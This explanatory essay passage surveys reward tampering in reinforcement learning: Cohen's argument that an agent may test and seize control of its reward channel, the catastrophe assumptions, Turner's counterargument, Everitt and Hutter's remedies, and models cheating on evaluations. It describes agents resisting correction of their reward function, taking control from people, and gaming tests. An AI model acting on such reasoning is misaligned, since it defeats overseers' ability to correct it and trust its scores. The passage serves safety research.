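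In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. This removes the problem of choosing the right goal, since the number is correct by assumption. The agent can still explain its rewards with either a "distal" model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a "proximal" model, in which it is the number the camera reads.

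The two numbers have always been the same, so both models fit all the evidence, and Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. The agent can test which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the distal model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and prevent interference.

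The argument rests on six assumptions, each of which could fail for some agents.

| Assumption about the agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A program for one narrow task may not need any |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | Designers could make an agent that avoids uncertain plans |
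| It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start | A chess program has a much simpler explanation in winning |
| It can test the two models cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little time to benefit |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | Its designers may have sealed it off from the outside world |
| It can defeat people who try to stop it | It may not be much more capable than they are |

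In the living room example, whether the robot should test the cup depends on both the prior plausibility that the cup works and the reward lost by testing it. Suppose the robot loses one cycle's average reward, 0.65, by trying the cup, and gains 0.35 in each later cycle if the cup works. If the robot thinks the cup has a 10 per cent chance of working, the test is worthwhile when at least 19 cycles remain. If the proximal model takes 20 more bits to describe, a prior like AIXI's gives it a chance of about one in a million, and the test is worthwhile only when about 1.9 million cycles remain.

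Much therefore depends on how much more complicated the proximal model is. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than an explanation that includes the Earth and a computer simulating the game. An agent that works in the outside world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. If designers added a button for people to cancel rewards when something has blocked the camera, the agent could adopt the model "the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which is only slightly longer. Cohen would like researchers to study whether such measures could ever make the proximal model complicated enough for the agent to ignore.

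The first four assumptions are enough for the agent to tamper with its reward, and adding the last two makes the result catastrophic. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that the agent could always use more energy to protect its sensors, even against a remote chance of a comet strike, and might leave none for growing food. Cohen reasons that people would shut down an agent that tampered openly without first taking control, so a far-sighted agent would seek control first. The argument is coherent, but whether any available actions would give an agent such control depends on the world and on how people deploy the agent. The case for tampering is stronger than the case for catastrophe because it needs fewer assumptions.

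### Whether training produces reward-seekers

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that researchers shouldn't assume a trained agent's goal is reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, such an agent would choose to receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any. The robot that uses the cup would qualify if it reliably made such choices.

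Turner argues that reward only makes the actions that earn it more likely during training, which does not require the resulting policy to represent reward or have it as a goal. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment.

Suppose an untrained robot has a one-in-a-million chance of trying the cup in each training episode, and this chance rises only if the robot tries it and gets a reward. Over 10,000 episodes, the robot has a 99 per cent chance of never trying it. If it never does, training produces a robot that warms rooms. If the robot had used the cup early on, the same algorithm would have made it more likely to do so again. AIXI, by contrast, can work out that the cup might increase its reward before ever touching it.

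In the podcast, Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it goes along. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could be far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to. To him, a chess program that just wants to win is one that is overwhelmingly biased towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning.

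Evolution is a possible counterexample. It selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only through real lives, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in simulated situations and correct it much sooner. The methods in Turner's argument lack such a model, so this answer doesn't apply to them.

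Turner and Cohen therefore disagree less than the title of Turner's post suggests. Turner shows that a policy can earn high rewards in training without seeking reward, while Cohen is concerned with agents that keep working out where their rewards come from. Legg and Hutter's measure favours Cohen's kind of agent, because an agent can do well across their environments only if it uses rewards to find out what each one requires. A robot that refuses to use the cup gets 3.6 when it could have had 5. AIXI, which has the highest possible score, is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, but a system that people have trained to be useful need not be one.

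### Changing what the agent maximises

In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can change the reward function, which in the living room example means rewriting the list of rewards so that cold earns 1. Or it can change the information the function receives, as the robot does with the cup.

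For the first kind of tampering, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* proposes current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent predicts each plan's results and judges them by its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function.

A more radical remedy is to define utility on the state of the world. The agent uses everything it has observed to estimate the room's temperature and values the estimated temperature instead of the thermometer's reading. The table gives the value of three plans over six percepts under each approach.

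| Plan | Rewards that would arrive | Current list, applied to the thermometer's reading | Current list, applied to the room's estimated temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the heater as well as possible | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Rewrite the list and leave the room cold | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the cup and leave the room cold | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues analyse such designs with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent may have a reason to change something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to whatever it maximises. In the ordinary design, one chain leads from the action through the future list to the future rewards. Current-RF optimization removes this chain, because no action can change the current list. The chain through the thermometer remains, so the robot still prefers the cup.

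Judging plans by the current list also causes a problem when the designers want to correct a mistake in it. If the robot foresees that it will later act on the corrected list, it expects to do worse by the current one, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. If it ignores this effect, it has no such reason but may make plans it later abandons. The remedy also assumes that the robot knows the list. If it must infer the list from its rewards, it again faces Cohen's two explanations.

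If the robot values its estimate of the room's temperature instead of the thermometer reading, it has no reason to put the thermometer in a cup of warm water, because it knows the room would still be cold. Hibbard recommends this approach in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, and acknowledges that it needs an accurate model of the environment. He replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems anyway, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

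That reply leaves out the harder task of specifying the goal. A designer has to identify "the temperature of the room" within a model that the agent may have learned by itself, and most goals are much less definite than a temperature. A utility function built in this way also ties the agent to one goal, the limitation that led Legg and Hutter to use rewards.

Cohen suggests leaving the reward in place and limiting the agent. In one design, the agent is sealed in a room with a human operator and cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent might still manipulate the operator, but would gain nothing from influencing what the operator does afterwards. People outside would benefit only from what the operator had understood. In another design, the agent judges every plan by the least favourable of several plausible models. The robot would then value the cup at 0 and never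 try it, because in one of its models only the room's temperature counts. Such caution could also keep it from trying useful things that nobody has done before.

### Scoring an agent that cheats

The same problem affects tests. For identical behavior, the robot scores 5 if the tester reads the thermometer in the cup and 0 if the tester reads a second one on the wall.

The choice of standard can greatly change a result. Suppose a tester estimates the length of tasks that a language model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. If the model cheats on many of the longer tasks, the estimate might be 10 hours when cheating counts as failure and 250 hours when it counts as success.

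The two estimates would differ by a factor of 25, although they describe the same model. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. If passing the test earns the reward, Legg and Hutter's formula corresponds to the higher figure. To defend the lower figure, a tester needs a standard of success separate from the reward signal and a way to recognise when an agent has earned the reward without meeting that standard.
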